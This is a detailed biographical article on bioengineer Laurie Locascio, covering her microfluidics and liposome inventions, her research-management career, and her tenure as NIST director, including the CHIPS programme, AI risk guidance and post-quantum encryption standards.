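# Laurie Locascio: from bioengineering research to director of NIST and head of ANSI

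## What did Locascio study, and what did she invent at NIST?

Laurie E. Locascio is an American bioengineer who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from April 2022 to December 2024 and has led the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) since January 2025. She joined NIST as a researcher in 1986 and moved into management during her 31 years there. From 2017, she ran research for two University of Maryland campuses until President Biden chose her to direct NIST. She has published 115 scientific papers and is an inventor on 12 patents in bioengineering and analytical chemistry.

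NIST, founded in 1901, is a laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff develop measurements, guidance and technical standards, and it is not chiefly a regulator. Much of their work is measurement science, the study of how to measure something accurately, state the uncertainty, and let others reproduce the result. NIST's *FY 24 Technology Partnerships Office Yearbook* lists, for example, agreements to study a reference material of frozen human urine containing albumin and creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys. A hospital laboratory can test such a material and compare its reading with NIST's value to learn how far off its instrument is.

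ANSI is a private non-profit that coordinates the US system of voluntary standards and represents the country in international standards bodies. A voluntary consensus standard is a technical specification that interested parties agree on under open procedures. Unlike a regulation, which a government agency issues and can enforce with penalties, a voluntary standard doesn't bind a manufacturer unless a law or contract adopts it.

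### Training

Locascio earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry from James Madison University in 1983. In a NIST interview while she was director, she recalled that courses in biology and biochemistry had drawn her towards health care. Bioengineering was then so new, she said, that only a couple of American universities taught it at graduate level. She chose the University of Utah, where researchers were developing the first artificial heart, and finished a master's degree in bioengineering in 1986. NIST hired her straight afterwards.

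She earned her doctorate 13 years later at another university, although short biographies often confuse the two degrees. *Locascio Nominated to Return to NIST as Director* (2021), from the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, reports that she realized she would need a doctorate to become a top researcher. Her division chief, Willie May, encouraged her to get one. NIST enabled her to study toxicology full time at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, and she completed the degree in 1999. Cheng Lee supervised her dissertation, *Miniaturization of Bioassays for Analytical Toxicology*, which dealt with shrinking tests that use biological material to detect or measure a substance.

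Locascio published her early work under the name Locascio-Brown. In a 1990 paper with A. L. Plant and V. Horvath, she described an assay, similar to a blood test, that used liposomes, which are tiny hollow spheres of fatty molecules that can carry another substance inside. Her interest in liposomes therefore predates the patents that made it known by at least a decade.

Most of the inventions date from around 2000, when, by her account, she had an unusually lively group of researchers in her laboratory. She also gave some of the credit to NIST's research funding, much of which is in the institute's own budget, so its scientists spend less time than academics writing proposals. Her colleagues appear as inventors on the patents she describes. She and Javier Atencia studied chemotaxis, the movement of living cells towards a chemical that attracts them, and Atencia founded a company on the resulting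 patents to detect bacteria in food. In EngineerGirl's *Laurie Locascio*, a profile for young readers, Locascio wrote that she had left her own start-up to become director and hoped to go back, but she did not name the firm.

### Channels in plastic

Most of this work is in microfluidics, the handling of very small volumes of liquid in channels about as wide as a hair. When Locascio's group took it up in the late 1990s, most researchers cut their channels into silicon or glass with methods borrowed from the electronics industry. These methods are precise, but they are slow and too expensive for a device that a hospital must throw away after one patient's sample. Jahn, Vreeland and colleagues described one such chip in their 2004 paper *Controlled Vesicle Self-Assembly in Continuous Two Phase Flow Microfluidic Channels*. They coated a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, transferred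 the channel pattern to it, etched the channels with a hot alkaline solution, and bonded a glass lid to the wafer for an hour at 400 °C under 800 volts.

The alternative was to press the channels into plastic. In the simplest version, the maker lays a thin wire on a plastic sheet and presses it in with heat, which leaves a straight groove as wide as the wire. For more complicated layouts, the maker etches a silicon wafer so that the channel pattern stands up as ridges, then presses the wafer into one sheet after another. A second sheet laid over the grooves closes them into channels. Martynova, Locascio, Michael Gaitan, Gary Kramer, Richard Christensen and William MacCrehan published this work in 1997 as *Fabrication of Plastic Microfluid Channels by Imprinting Methods*.

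Silicon is brittle, and repeated heating and cooling under pressure soon ruined the templates. By 2000 the group had found that it could imprint at room temperature, using pressure alone. One template then yielded over 100 devices, up from about 10. Since the template is the part that still needs the slow silicon process, making it last ten times as long removes most of the cost that plastic was meant to avoid.

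Locascio has said that most microfluidic devices in medicine are now made of polymer and that her group was "one of the first" to make them that way. The 1997 date is consistent with that modest claim. She named Gaitan, David Ross and Tim Johnson among those who shared the early patents.

### Concentrating a sample with heat

An analysis in a chip's small channels may need only a nanolitre of sample, but filling the reservoir and connecting channels takes so much more that about 99.9% of the sample is wasted. If the sample is dilute, the nanolitre that reaches the detector may also hold too few molecules to register. Ross and Locascio looked for a way to concentrate the molecules from a larger volume at one spot before measuring them.

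Their method, which Ross and Locascio (2002), in *Microfluidic Temperature Gradient Focusing*, introduced, sets two motions against each other. An electric field pulls charged molecules along the channel at what chemists call their electrophoretic velocity. At the same time the liquid as a whole flows the other way, at the bulk velocity. The molecules stop wherever the two cancel:

bulk velocity + electrophoretic velocity = 0

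In a uniform channel, this condition would hold everywhere or nowhere. Ross and Locascio made it hold at a single point by heating one part of the channel and cooling another, which varied the electrophoretic velocity along the channel.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the molecules gather. Suppose the field drives a molecule to the right at 100 micrometres per second in the cold part of the channel, on the left, but at only 77 in the hot part, on the right, while the liquid flows to the left at 90. The molecule then moves right at 10 in the cold part and left at 13 in the hot part. Molecules from both sides therefore collect at the place in between where the field drives them at exactly 90, and any that stray from it return. Molecules that respond differently to the field collect at a different place, so the same channel can also separate a mixture.

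Heat alone does not produce this effect, and the reason is the least obvious part of the invention. Warm water is less viscous, which lets the molecule move more easily. It also lets the salt ions in the buffer (the solution that holds acidity steady) move more easily, so the buffer conducts better and, at a constant current, the electric field weakens. These two changes cancel exactly. In the patent, Ross and Locascio (2006), in *Fluidic Temperature Gradient Focusing*, wrote the velocity that remains as follows, with simplified symbols here:

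electrophoretic velocity = E₀ × μ₀ × f(T) / g(T)

E₀ is the field at 20 °C and μ₀ is the molecule's mobility at that temperature. The function f(T) describes how temperature affects the buffer's conductivity, apart from effects due to viscosity, and g(T) does the same for the molecule. If both are constant, the velocity is the same at every temperature and nothing collects. The method needs a buffer whose ionic strength, roughly its concentration of free ions, changes with temperature. Ross and Locascio used a mixture of Tris and boric acid, for which f falls from 1 at 20 °C to 0.77 at 70 °C, the 23% difference in the example above.

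To test how much the method could concentrate a sample, they sealed a channel in thin polycarbonate, a clear plastic, and pressed the chip onto three copper blocks, the middle one heated and the outer two water-cooled. In 100 minutes, the peak concentration of a fluorescent dye rose from 8 nanomoles per litre to more than 80 micromoles per litre, an increase of more than 10,000-fold. A simpler version used the electric current, instead of the blocks, to heat the channel. Current warms a narrow channel more than a wide one, so a tapered channel creates a temperature gradient. With 1,900 volts applied across about two centimetres, dye collected where the wide and narrow sections met, and its concentration there rose roughly a hundredfold per minute.

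The older methods that Ross and Locascio listed for comparison concentrated samples less or had narrower uses. Sample stacking, in which molecules slow down and bunch up as they cross from one buffer into another, concentrated samples 100- to 1,000-fold. Sweeping reached 5,000-fold, but only for small, water-repelling molecules. Isoelectric focusing, the standard way to concentrate proteins, collects each protein at the acidity where it has no net charge, which is also where most proteins dissolve poorly.

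The new method works only on charged molecules and particles. A higher voltage collects molecules faster but requires a faster opposing flow, which smears the peak. The patent's 10,000-fold measurement used a small dye, which is an easy case, although the 2002 paper also covers amino acids, DNA, proteins and particles.

### Liposomes to order

The liposome work began as basic research. According to a 2016 NIST account, Gaitan and Locascio wanted to watch single molecules in liquid. Other researchers had fixed such molecules to glass slides, which are quite unlike the inside of a cell, and a liposome offered a more natural container. The use in medicine became clear later. A liposome can carry a drug, but its size affects how fast the body clears it and so how much of the drug the patient receives.

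The usual methods of making liposomes controlled their size poorly. A chemist would mix lipids, which are fatty molecules, into water in a vessel a few centimetres across, while a liposome is about 100 nanometres wide. Conditions varied across the vessel, so the liposomes came out in many sizes, and the chemist then had to force them through a filter or break them up with sound.

Andreas Jahn, Wyatt Vreeland, Locascio and Gaitan moved the mixing into a channel at most 200 micrometres wide and 40 micrometres deep. Jahn was a guest researcher and Vreeland a postdoctoral fellow. At a cross-shaped junction, a central stream of lipids dissolved in isopropyl alcohol met a stream of salty buffer from each side. Liquids in such narrow channels flow in parallel layers without turbulence, so the buffer squeezed the alcohol into a thin ribbon. Alcohol then diffused out of the ribbon and water diffused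 in. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a ribbon a tenth as wide mixes a hundred times faster. Once the alcohol was too dilute to keep the lipids dissolved, they assembled into liposomes.

The team could see this happen because they had added a dye that glows more brightly inside a lipid membrane. A bright ridge appeared along the border between alcohol and water just past the junction. The liposomes also trapped a second dye, which was dissolved in the buffer, as they would trap a water-soluble drug.

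They presented the results in June 2004 at a workshop on Hilton Head Island, South Carolina. They kept the alcohol stream at one microlitre per minute, varied the buffer flow, and measured the liposomes by light scattering. The last column below gives the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Flow ratio | Mean diameter (nm) | Standard deviation (nm) | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
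| 2 | 233 | 68 | 29% |
| 10 | 207 | 46 | 22% |
| 20 | 150 | 40 | 27% |
| 30 | 106 | 28 | 26% |
| 40 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Jahn and colleagues defined the flow ratio as the centre flow of alcohol over the total side flow of buffer, which appears to be inverted. A ratio of 40 would then mean forty times as much alcohol as buffer, and the alcohol could hardly have formed a thin ribbon. The figures make sense if the ratio is buffer to alcohol, with more buffer giving a narrower ribbon and smaller liposomes.

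The table shows clear control over the average size, since changing the pump setting on one chip varies it by more than a factor of two. The evidence for uniformity is weaker. The standard deviation drops from 68 to 20 nanometres, but the liposomes also shrink, so the spread relative to the mean falls only from about 29% to 20%, with a rise in between. "Monodisperse", the abstract's word for particles of a single size, is generous for most of these batches. In the patent application that NIST filed in 2004 under the same title, the inventors gave a lower relative spread of 15 to 20%. One worked example, with a mean of 133 nanometres and a standard deviation of 26, falls just within that range.

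The inventors also changed their minds about the cause. In 2004 they attributed much of the effect to shear, the drag between layers of liquid moving at different speeds. In *Microfluidic Directed Formation of Liposomes of Controlled Size*, Jahn, Vreeland and colleagues (2007), now including Don DeVoe, found that the width of the alcohol stream and its mixing by diffusion mattered more. By then they could tune the liposomes' mean size from 50 to 150 nanometres.

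### The patent and the COVID-19 vaccines

In her NIST interview, Locascio claimed that the lipid formulation she had invented with Vreeland, Gaitan, Jahn and Joseph Reiner was "how the COVID-19 vaccines were created". She added that some of the early instruments for making the vaccines drew on NIST patents.

The first statement is fair as a description of the chemistry. Messenger RNA vaccines carry the RNA in lipid nanoparticles, which are related to liposomes. To make them, a chemist dissolves lipids in alcohol and RNA in acidic water, then mixes the two quickly. One of the lipids becomes positively charged in the acid and binds the negatively charged RNA. As the alcohol is diluted, the lipids close around the RNA. The NIST chip also relied on lipids assembling when the alcohol they are dissolved in mixes with water.

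NIST did not discover that event, but its team added control of the mixing at very small scale. In 2004, Jahn and colleagues cited established methods, including one that S. Batzri and E. D. Korn published in 1973, which made liposomes by injecting lipids in ethanol into water, and a 2002 improvement on ethanol injection by A. Wagner and others. The NIST team's 2004 liposomes held dye, not RNA, and the recipe had no charge-switching lipid, although the patent application listed RNA among the things a liposome might carry.

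The claim looks doubtful when applied to manufacturing. At the highest setting in the table, the 2004 chip passed about 41 microlitres a minute, or about 59 millilitres a day. In *Scalable mRNA and siRNA Lipid Nanoparticle Production Using a Parallelized Microfluidic Device*, Shepherd, Warzecha and colleagues (2021) still described throughput as the obstacle that had held microfluidic production back, when vaccine factories were already running at full scale. They addressed it by running many mixing channels side by side on one device. A later paper, *Automated and Parallelized Microfluidic Generation of Large and Precisely Defined Lipid Nanoparticle* (2026), credits recently developed parallel silicon chips with scaling production over three orders of magnitude. Channels of the NIST type are therefore unlikely to have mixed the mass-produced doses. Her remark about "early instruments" is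 narrower and could well refer to bench machines for small test batches, but she named no instrument, manufacturer or patent, and the remark rests on her word.

The patent's history does little to support the claim. Jahn and colleagues filed a provisional application in November 2003 and the full one on 21 July 2004. The patent office granted the patent on 1 December 2015, more than eleven years later. Jahn and colleagues' patent of the same title (2015) covers liposomes 100 to 300 nanometres across with a size distribution of 20% or less. If "size distribution" means standard deviation divided by mean, only the last row of the 2004 table meets that limit. Gaitan called the patent fundamental because it protects a process rather than one particular device. A second patent, *Microfluidic apparatus to control liposome formation* (Gaitan, Jahn and colleagues, 2014), was granted a year earlier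 and added Reiner as an inventor.

In November 2016 the institute advertised both to companies in NIST's *Notice of Availability for Licensing* (2016). An earlier licence may have gone to a maker of laboratory instruments, but the one on record went to PrecNA, LLC, in the 2024 fiscal year, when the first COVID-19 vaccines had been in use for nearly three years or more. PrecNA sells instruments and services for making customised lipid nanoparticles, including cartridges with microfluidic channels, according to its listing by a medical technology consortium (MTEC, *PrecNA LLC*). The fiscal year began in October 2023 and the patent's listed expiry date is 21 July 2024, so the patent protected the firm for less than ten months.

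## How did she move from the laboratory bench to research management?

Locascio did research for about 20 years, by her account in EngineerGirl, and took on larger management posts gradually. In the CV that Locascio sent to the Senate in 2021, she listed the staff and money she was responsible for in most of her NIST posts:

| Years | Post | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Leader of a group working on biosensors and microfluidics | 10 | $1 million |
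| 2002–2005 | Leader of a microfluidics group | 13 | $1.5 million |
| 2005–2011 | Chief, Biochemical Science Division | about 125 | $20 million |
| 2012–2016 | Director, Material Measurement Laboratory | about 1,000 | $170 million |
| 2017 | Acting associate director for laboratory programs | all NIST laboratories | not given |

After her first spell as a group leader, she returned to research and finished her doctorate. Her decisive step into management was her appointment to lead the division, which had nearly ten times as many staff as her second group. She dates the appointment to 2005, while AIP dates it to 2006.

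### Running a division

The Biochemical Science Division, NIST's only bioscience division, did research and developed standards for health care, environmental work and manufacturing. By Locascio's account, its budget grew by 40% in her six years there, and she built up its work on genes, proteins, cells and the manufacture of biological drugs. She also says she restored the division's morale, which is harder to check.

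She was still doing some research. Her name appears on microfluidics papers from every year that she ran the division, but her CV lists only three journal papers from 2012 or later. One of those, written with Willie May and others in 2014, is about making biomedical measurements reproducible.

She also began to work on standards outside NIST. In 2005 and 2006 she chaired a Department of Homeland Security task group that wrote a national standard for collecting powders that might be biological weapons. It covers how to gather visible powder from a hard surface, first in bulk and then with a swab. From 2007 she led a US working group on the health and safety of nanomaterials for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and from 2011 to 2013 she convened the international group. ANSI, which she would later lead, gave her its Meritorious Service Award in 2014.

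The Institute for Bioscience and Biotechnology Research, which NIST and the University of Maryland run jointly in Rockville, Maryland, also dates from this period. AIP credits Locascio with helping to establish it while she headed the Material Measurement Laboratory. Locascio writes that she "recreated" the partnership earlier, as division chief, which implies that the two institutions had worked together before. She says the partners set up facilities there to analyse the structure of drugs made from biological molecules. She sat on the institute's steering committee from 2014 to 2017, so she was involved with it in both posts, but she was one of several people behind it.

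### The Material Measurement Laboratory

In 2012 Locascio became director of the Material Measurement Laboratory, which handles chemical, biological and materials measurement for NIST. The laboratory had staff at eight sites, from Gaithersburg to Honolulu. Its products include measurement methods, checked data collections and certified reference materials. It also managed the reference material service for all of NIST.

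A certified reference material is a batch of a substance, divided into many near-identical units and sold with a certificate. The certificate states the amount of a particular component and an uncertainty, usually a range that should contain the true value with about 95% confidence. Suppose NIST certifies the cholesterol in a frozen blood serum at 200 ± 2 milligrams per decilitre (these numbers are invented). A hospital laboratory tests a vial and gets 208. Since the true value is probably between 198 and 202, the instrument is reading 6 to 10 units too high, apart from any random scatter in its results. If the result had been 201, the laboratory could not have told whether the instrument was wrong. Test manufacturers can use the same serum to calibrate their tests, so that a patient gets comparable results at different hospitals.

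The laboratory grew only modestly under her. In 2013, NIST reported that it had more than 900 staff and visiting scientists and a budget of more than $160 million. She mostly changed how it was organised. She rearranged its divisions, created an Office of Data and Informatics, and set up partnerships with Stanford University in synthetic biology and genomics and with a group of Chicago institutions in materials research. In 2017, the American Chemical Society gave her its Earle B. Barnes Award for leadership in chemical research management.

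That year she also became acting associate director for laboratory programs, in charge of all of NIST's laboratories in Maryland and Colorado. She and the University of Maryland (2017), which announced her next job, count seven laboratories, while AIP counts five. The higher count probably includes two facilities that NIST opens to outside researchers, one for neutron measurements and one for nanotechnology.

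During those months she began work on a long-term strategic plan that Congress had required, the laboratories' first since 1981. She left before the end of the year, without finishing it.

### Her case for federal measurement research

On 28 June 2017 Locascio testified before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee. The Trump administration had recently proposed a budget that would have cut NIST's laboratories by 13%, according to Representative Daniel Lipinski in the hearing transcript, *Material Science* (House Science Committee, 2017). Thomas (2017) reported in *At Materials Science Hearing, Science Committee Debates R&D Policy* that members of both parties praised federal materials research but disagreed about how the government should support it.

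Locascio mainly argued that some measurement problems hold back a whole industry, yet no single company has the equipment and expertise to solve them. In her written testimony, *Advances in Materials Sciences*, she gave the example of computer chips. As the parts of a chip shrank to a few nanometres, manufacturers needed to measure their shapes to within less than a nanometre, without destroying them. NIST scientists developed an X-ray method for doing this and ran courses to teach the industry how to use it.

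She added that NIST could bring competitors together because it did not regulate them and they trusted it as a neutral third party. In 3-D printing, for instance, a company that simulates a part on a computer needs a reliable way to check the simulation. NIST therefore organised a test in which several companies built the same part from the same starting materials while other teams tried to predict its shape and properties. NIST measured the parts and made the results available to everyone. More than 40 companies, universities and national laboratories took part.

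Some of the benefits she cited were less certain. She wrote that carmakers could save up to $200 million a year if better data on new alloys halved the number of trial versions they had to build. Her source was a remark by the head of NIST's automotive centre at a 2013 project meeting. She also cited an estimate from a NIST economic analysis that 3-D printing companies could save more than $4 billion a year if they met certain technical needs. Both figures are projections, and both came from NIST, the agency whose budget was under discussion.

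Much of the testimony was about "materials by design", in which researchers start from the properties they want and use data and computer models to choose what to make. She said the usual method, trial and error, could take 20 years or longer. General Electric, by contrast, had developed new jet engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15 (15 to 20 in her spoken statement). The example supports the method, but she did not say how much of the time saved was due to NIST. NIST's role was to make the data easier to find and share, as part of the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme of 18 federal agencies that began in 2011. Locascio had co-chaired its coordinating committee.

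She also described NIST's first prize competition, which it ran with the National Football League, General Electric and Under Armour to find better materials for protective gear. NIST tested the entries on equipment it had developed for soldiers' helmets, and some entries reduced impact force by up to 80% compared with conventional materials. Locascio told the committee that the prize had attracted people who had never thought of using their materials for protection.

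She did not mention the proposed cut in either statement. When a congressman asked about grants at a time of tight budgets, she said that NIST had faced "very hard decisions" but would keep funding university research because it needed to work with the best scientists outside government. Adam Schwartz, who directed the Ames Laboratory, was more direct, telling the committee that he could lose nearly 40% of his staff under the proposed 58% cut to his budget.

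### The only woman at the table

In March 2017 Locascio wrote a post for NIST's blog, *Who Are You, Little Girl?*, about her experience as a woman in science. The title comes from her first committee meeting with senior researchers, when she was in her thirties and one of two women among 40 people. The organisers split them into groups of five to discuss ideas for a funding agency. A prominent university scientist sat with his back to her and cut her off whenever she tried to speak. When she finally blurted out her idea, he called it a good one and asked, "Now, who are you, little girl?" He began to treat her differently only years later, once she was competing with him scientifically.

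She wrote that attitudes had improved a great deal since then and that she rarely felt people treated her differently because of her sex. But she was still the only woman in many of her meetings, and she admitted she had no good insight into how to increase the number of women in science.

In *Why Science Depends on Diversity*, a January 2017 essay in The Analytical Scientist, Locascio recommended a practice used by women on the White House staff, who repeated one another's ideas and named the person who had first proposed them. This makes it harder for others in a meeting to ignore an idea or credit it to someone else. She also urged leaders to ask for the views of people unlike themselves, since simply leaving room for them to speak favours the most persistent. At the June hearing she called for mentoring, adequate salaries and fair promotion. These proposals are sensible, but she gave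 no figures on whether they had changed the make-up of her own laboratory.

Locascio's advancement owed something to Willie May, the division chief who had encouraged her to take a doctorate. He later became director of NIST, and she says he supervised her as a young researcher, a division chief and a laboratory director. According to AIP, she said he "believed in me" and pushed her towards leadership when she had few women to follow. He was well placed to promote her as well as advise her, although her tributes do not mention any particular appointment. In *Statement of Laurie E. Locascio, Ph.D*, Locascio (2021) also thanked NIST as a whole for supporting her when many people did not readily accept women as scientific leaders.

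### Two campuses in Maryland

Locascio left NIST to become vice president for research at the University of Maryland on 1 October 2017. The university's announcement described a job at the College Park campus alone, with research worth more than half a billion dollars a year. Her role later grew to include the University of Maryland, Baltimore, a separate campus with a medical school, and she became the first person to hold the post for both. She was also a professor of bioengineering at College Park, with a second appointment in pharmacology at the Baltimore medical school.

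She brought the two research administrations together under one office, which managed grants and contracts for both campuses. The merger was not complete. Her CV lists some duties for College Park only, such as overseeing research on people and animals and turning inventions into businesses. When COVID-19 arrived, she was in charge of shutting down and restarting research at both campuses.

The university advertised its ranking in research spending more than any other result. The combined campuses spent $1.1 billion a year on research, which placed them 14th in the country and eighth among public institutions, according to the University of Maryland's *Biden Nominates Locascio to Lead NIST*. The figures come from a National Science Foundation survey, but they give little indication of whether research improved, because two campuses that report their spending as one will rank higher than either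 would alone, even if neither does any more work. In her CV, Locascio attributes the jump in the rankings to combining the figures.

In their farewell letter, *Congratulations to our Vice President for Research, Laurie Locascio*, the presidents of the two campuses called the $1.1 billion "external research funding" (Pines and Jarrell, 2022). The survey counts spending, including what universities pay from their own funds, so the campuses must have won less than that from outside.

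She claims that the research portfolio grew by about 15% in two and a half years. This would be better evidence of her influence, but she gives neither the starting figure nor how much of the growth was due to her office. The joint post continued after she left. When the university filled it again in June 2025, the two campuses were spending $1.4 billion a year and ranked 11th, according to the University of Maryland's *Patrick O’Shea Named New Vice President for Research* (2025). That comparison is fairer because both rankings combine the campuses, but nearly four years of the growth came after she handed over the office.

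Locascio launched and managed the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which works for the Department of Defense and serves the intelligence agencies. She reports that it grew from $2 million to $40 million in three years. She also supported a regional alliance for quantum research and a centre to help quantum start-ups. The university signed memoranda of understanding with Facebook, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the quantum computing company IonQ, among others. Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together, so they do not show how much research followed.

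She later said that she had left a start-up to direct NIST. The start-up probably dates from these years too, but her CV does not list it among her posts, and it is unclear what the company did.

Sources disagree about when she left Maryland. Her official Department of Commerce biography, *Laurie E. Locascio*, lists her as vice president until 2022. But in *CMNS Dean Varshney Named Interim Vice President for Research*, Pines told staff that the computer scientist Amitabh Varshney would take over on 11 October 2021, nine days before her Senate hearing. Varshney was to serve until the confirmation process ended, which it did in April 2022. She therefore stopped running the office in October 2021, although she may have kept some formal tie to the university until the Senate voted.

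## What did NIST do under her, and how much of it was her work?

Locascio directed NIST for two years and eight months. Most of its large projects then began with Congress, the White House or her predecessors. Her influence is easier to see in the causes she argued for and in how NIST cut back when its budget fell.

### The appointment

President Biden announced his choice of Locascio on 16 July 2021. She appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 20 October, and the committee approved her on 17 November, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Commerce Clears NIST Director Nomination*. The full Senate ended its session without voting on her, so the White House had to resubmit her name in January 2022. The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on 7 April, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo swore her in on 19 April.

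As NIST director, Locascio was also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. A law President Obama signed in January 2011 gave the director this second title, so she was the 17th director but only the fourth under secretary. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the director has "general supervision" of NIST and reports directly to the Commerce secretary, who formally appoints the rest of the staff.

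House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Nomination of Dr. Laurie Locascio to Lead NIST* (2021) described her as the third woman to lead the agency, while AIP said she would be the second woman confirmed by the Senate for the post. Both are right, because one of her two predecessors did not need a Senate vote. Arati Prabhakar was director from 1993 to 1997, and NIST's *Directors of the National Bureau of Standards* also lists Karen Brown, a deputy director who ran the agency as acting director in 2000 and 2001.

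Biographies usually date Locascio's resignation to 31 December 2024, the day before she started at ANSI. NIST (2025) gave the date as 28 December in a newsletter about its dealings with Congress.

### The agency she took over

NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.23 billion for the 2022 fiscal year. That total included $163 million for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, according to *NIST Budget Overview* (Boehm, 2022). Without those projects, the budget was $32 million, or about 3%, higher than the year before, while Biden had proposed an increase of 45%.

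Senator Roger Wicker told Locascio in written questions that NIST had put off $834.5 million of maintenance and that 58% of its facilities were in poor to critical condition. She replied in *Questions for the Record* (2021) that the infrastructure had been "in dire need of resources" when she left NIST in 2017 and still was. She had worked on the plan to renovate it.

At her hearing, she also promised to prioritize securing internet-connected devices and addressing the shortage of cybersecurity workers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Director Nominee Pledges to Prioritize IoT, Cyber Workforce Shortage*. Congress and the White House soon gave her bigger tasks.

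### The semiconductor programme

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, less than four months after Locascio took office. It provided $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States and $11 billion for research, which together were about forty times NIST's annual budget. Congress appropriated the money to the Department of Commerce, which ran the programme through two offices at NIST.

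The CHIPS Program Office handled the subsidies. A company applied with its plans for a factory and its workforce, and the office checked the plans and negotiated the terms. It then paid out an award in stages as the company reached agreed milestones. A separate research office managed the $11 billion. In written answers to the House Science Committee, NIST (2024) set out the main plans:

| Research programme | Purpose | Planned or awarded |
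|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | Shared facilities, research and training | Over $5 billion planned |
| Advanced packaging | Better ways to connect and enclose finished chips | About $3 billion planned |
| Digital twins institute | Computer models that engineers use to test changes to a production line | Up to $285 million planned |
| Measurement science | New instruments, methods and data analysis for chipmakers | Over $100 million awarded in the first year |

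Both offices belonged to the agency Locascio supervised, but she reported to Raimondo, and members of Congress treated Raimondo as the person in charge. Representative Andrea Salinas and her colleagues, for example, wrote to the secretary when they wanted assurances about the quality of jobs at the new factories. NIST credited the research office with deciding to set up one national institute for digital twins. The department announced that institute's $285 million award on 3 January 2025, after Locascio had left.

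She still had to answer for the programme. After her May 2024 hearing, two representatives asked what would happen if a subsidised company broke the law on trade unions. NIST replied that breaking labour law "may affect" the company's milestone payments, but did not promise to take the money back.

In 2023 NIST called the programme a key priority for her, and MeriTalk later reported that she had overseen the distribution of more than $8 billion. Neither said that she chose the recipients. The measurement research was closest to her expertise. In 2017 she told Congress that chipmakers needed better ways to measure very small parts, and the new law funded this kind of work, but that does not show that she designed the research. Congress created the programme, Raimondo led it, and Locascio ran the agency that housed it.

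### Artificial intelligence

On instructions from Congress, NIST had begun its AI Risk Management Framework before Locascio became director. When Wicker asked her about it in 2021, she said wider use of AI in banking, transport and medicine depended on confidence that the algorithms were "secure, unbiased, and explainable". NIST issued the framework in January 2023, nine months into her term.

The framework is voluntary guidance. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for an AI system's risks, works out what could go wrong in a particular use, measures those risks and chooses how to deal with them. A bank, for example, might test whether a lending model wrongly rejects some groups of applicants more often than others, then correct the model, limit its use or abandon it. Locascio inherited the project and promoted it, but NIST's staff developed it with companies and other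 outside groups.

The US AI Safety Institute began during her term, at the White House's initiative. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST a list of AI tasks with deadlines. Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo announced the institute days later, and Raimondo announced its director in February 2024. The institute was to test the most advanced models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to write voluntary guidelines for developers.

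Locascio's part was to find room and money for the institute and to defend it in Congress. In May 2024 she told the House Science Committee that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute and that continuing its work without more would be "very, very tough", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). The administration had requested $50 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, including $40.1 million for the institute. Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, later asked why the institute had taken until 21 May to publish a document describing its aims. NIST answered that the institute's director had been in the job for only about three months and had needed to hire a team and consult outsiders. That explains the delay after the director started in February, but not the three months before.

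The committee's leaders had already written to Locascio in December 2023 about how NIST would award money for AI safety research. They warned that experts disagreed about how to define or measure safety, according to a WIRED story that AIPressRoom reposted. They also wanted NIST to hold the researchers it funded to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal money. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to funding for RAND, a research organisation that had taken money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. A critic quoted in the article objected to RAND receiving government money for the same work.

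A NIST spokesperson said that the agency would respond to the letter "through the appropriate channels". NIST also said it was "exploring options for a competitive process", in which researchers would apply for the money and NIST would compare their proposals. Such a process would have addressed much of the lawmakers' concern, but NIST did not commit to it.

At the May hearing, Representative Valerie Foushee, who had signed the letter, asked Locascio whether the institute would concentrate on threats to human existence at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. Locascio answered that it would focus on "safety science" and promised that everything it did would be based on science. Her answer addressed the demand for rigour, but she did not say which harms would come first.

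Two of the letter's signers, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, supported the institute and led a request in February 2024 for an extra $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, described this in *NIST Announcements* (2025) as "transforming" the institute. The framework remains voluntary. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

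### Encryption, a collapsed building and small manufacturers

In August 2024 NIST published three encryption standards designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Much of today's encryption depends on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful amount of time, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. The new standards use mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard for both kinds of computer. One standard lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two create digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

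Locascio presided over the selection and publication of the standards but did not start the project. NIST began the public competition behind them in 2016, when she was running a different laboratory, and chose the first four methods in July 2022, soon after her return. In her May 2024 testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, she asked for a $13.9 million increase for quantum research, which would also help put such encryption into use.

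She also inherited the investigation into Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, that partly collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST (2022) listed it among her responsibilities on the day she took office. NIST investigates the technical causes of such failures and can recommend changes to building codes, but other authorities decide whether to adopt them. By 2023 its investigators had found that parts of the pool deck were much weaker than the code required. Locascio had told Senator Rick Scott that finishing the work "in a timely manner" was critical, but the investigation was still open when she left, three and a half years after the collapse. The sources do not show whether her decisions sped it up or slowed it down.

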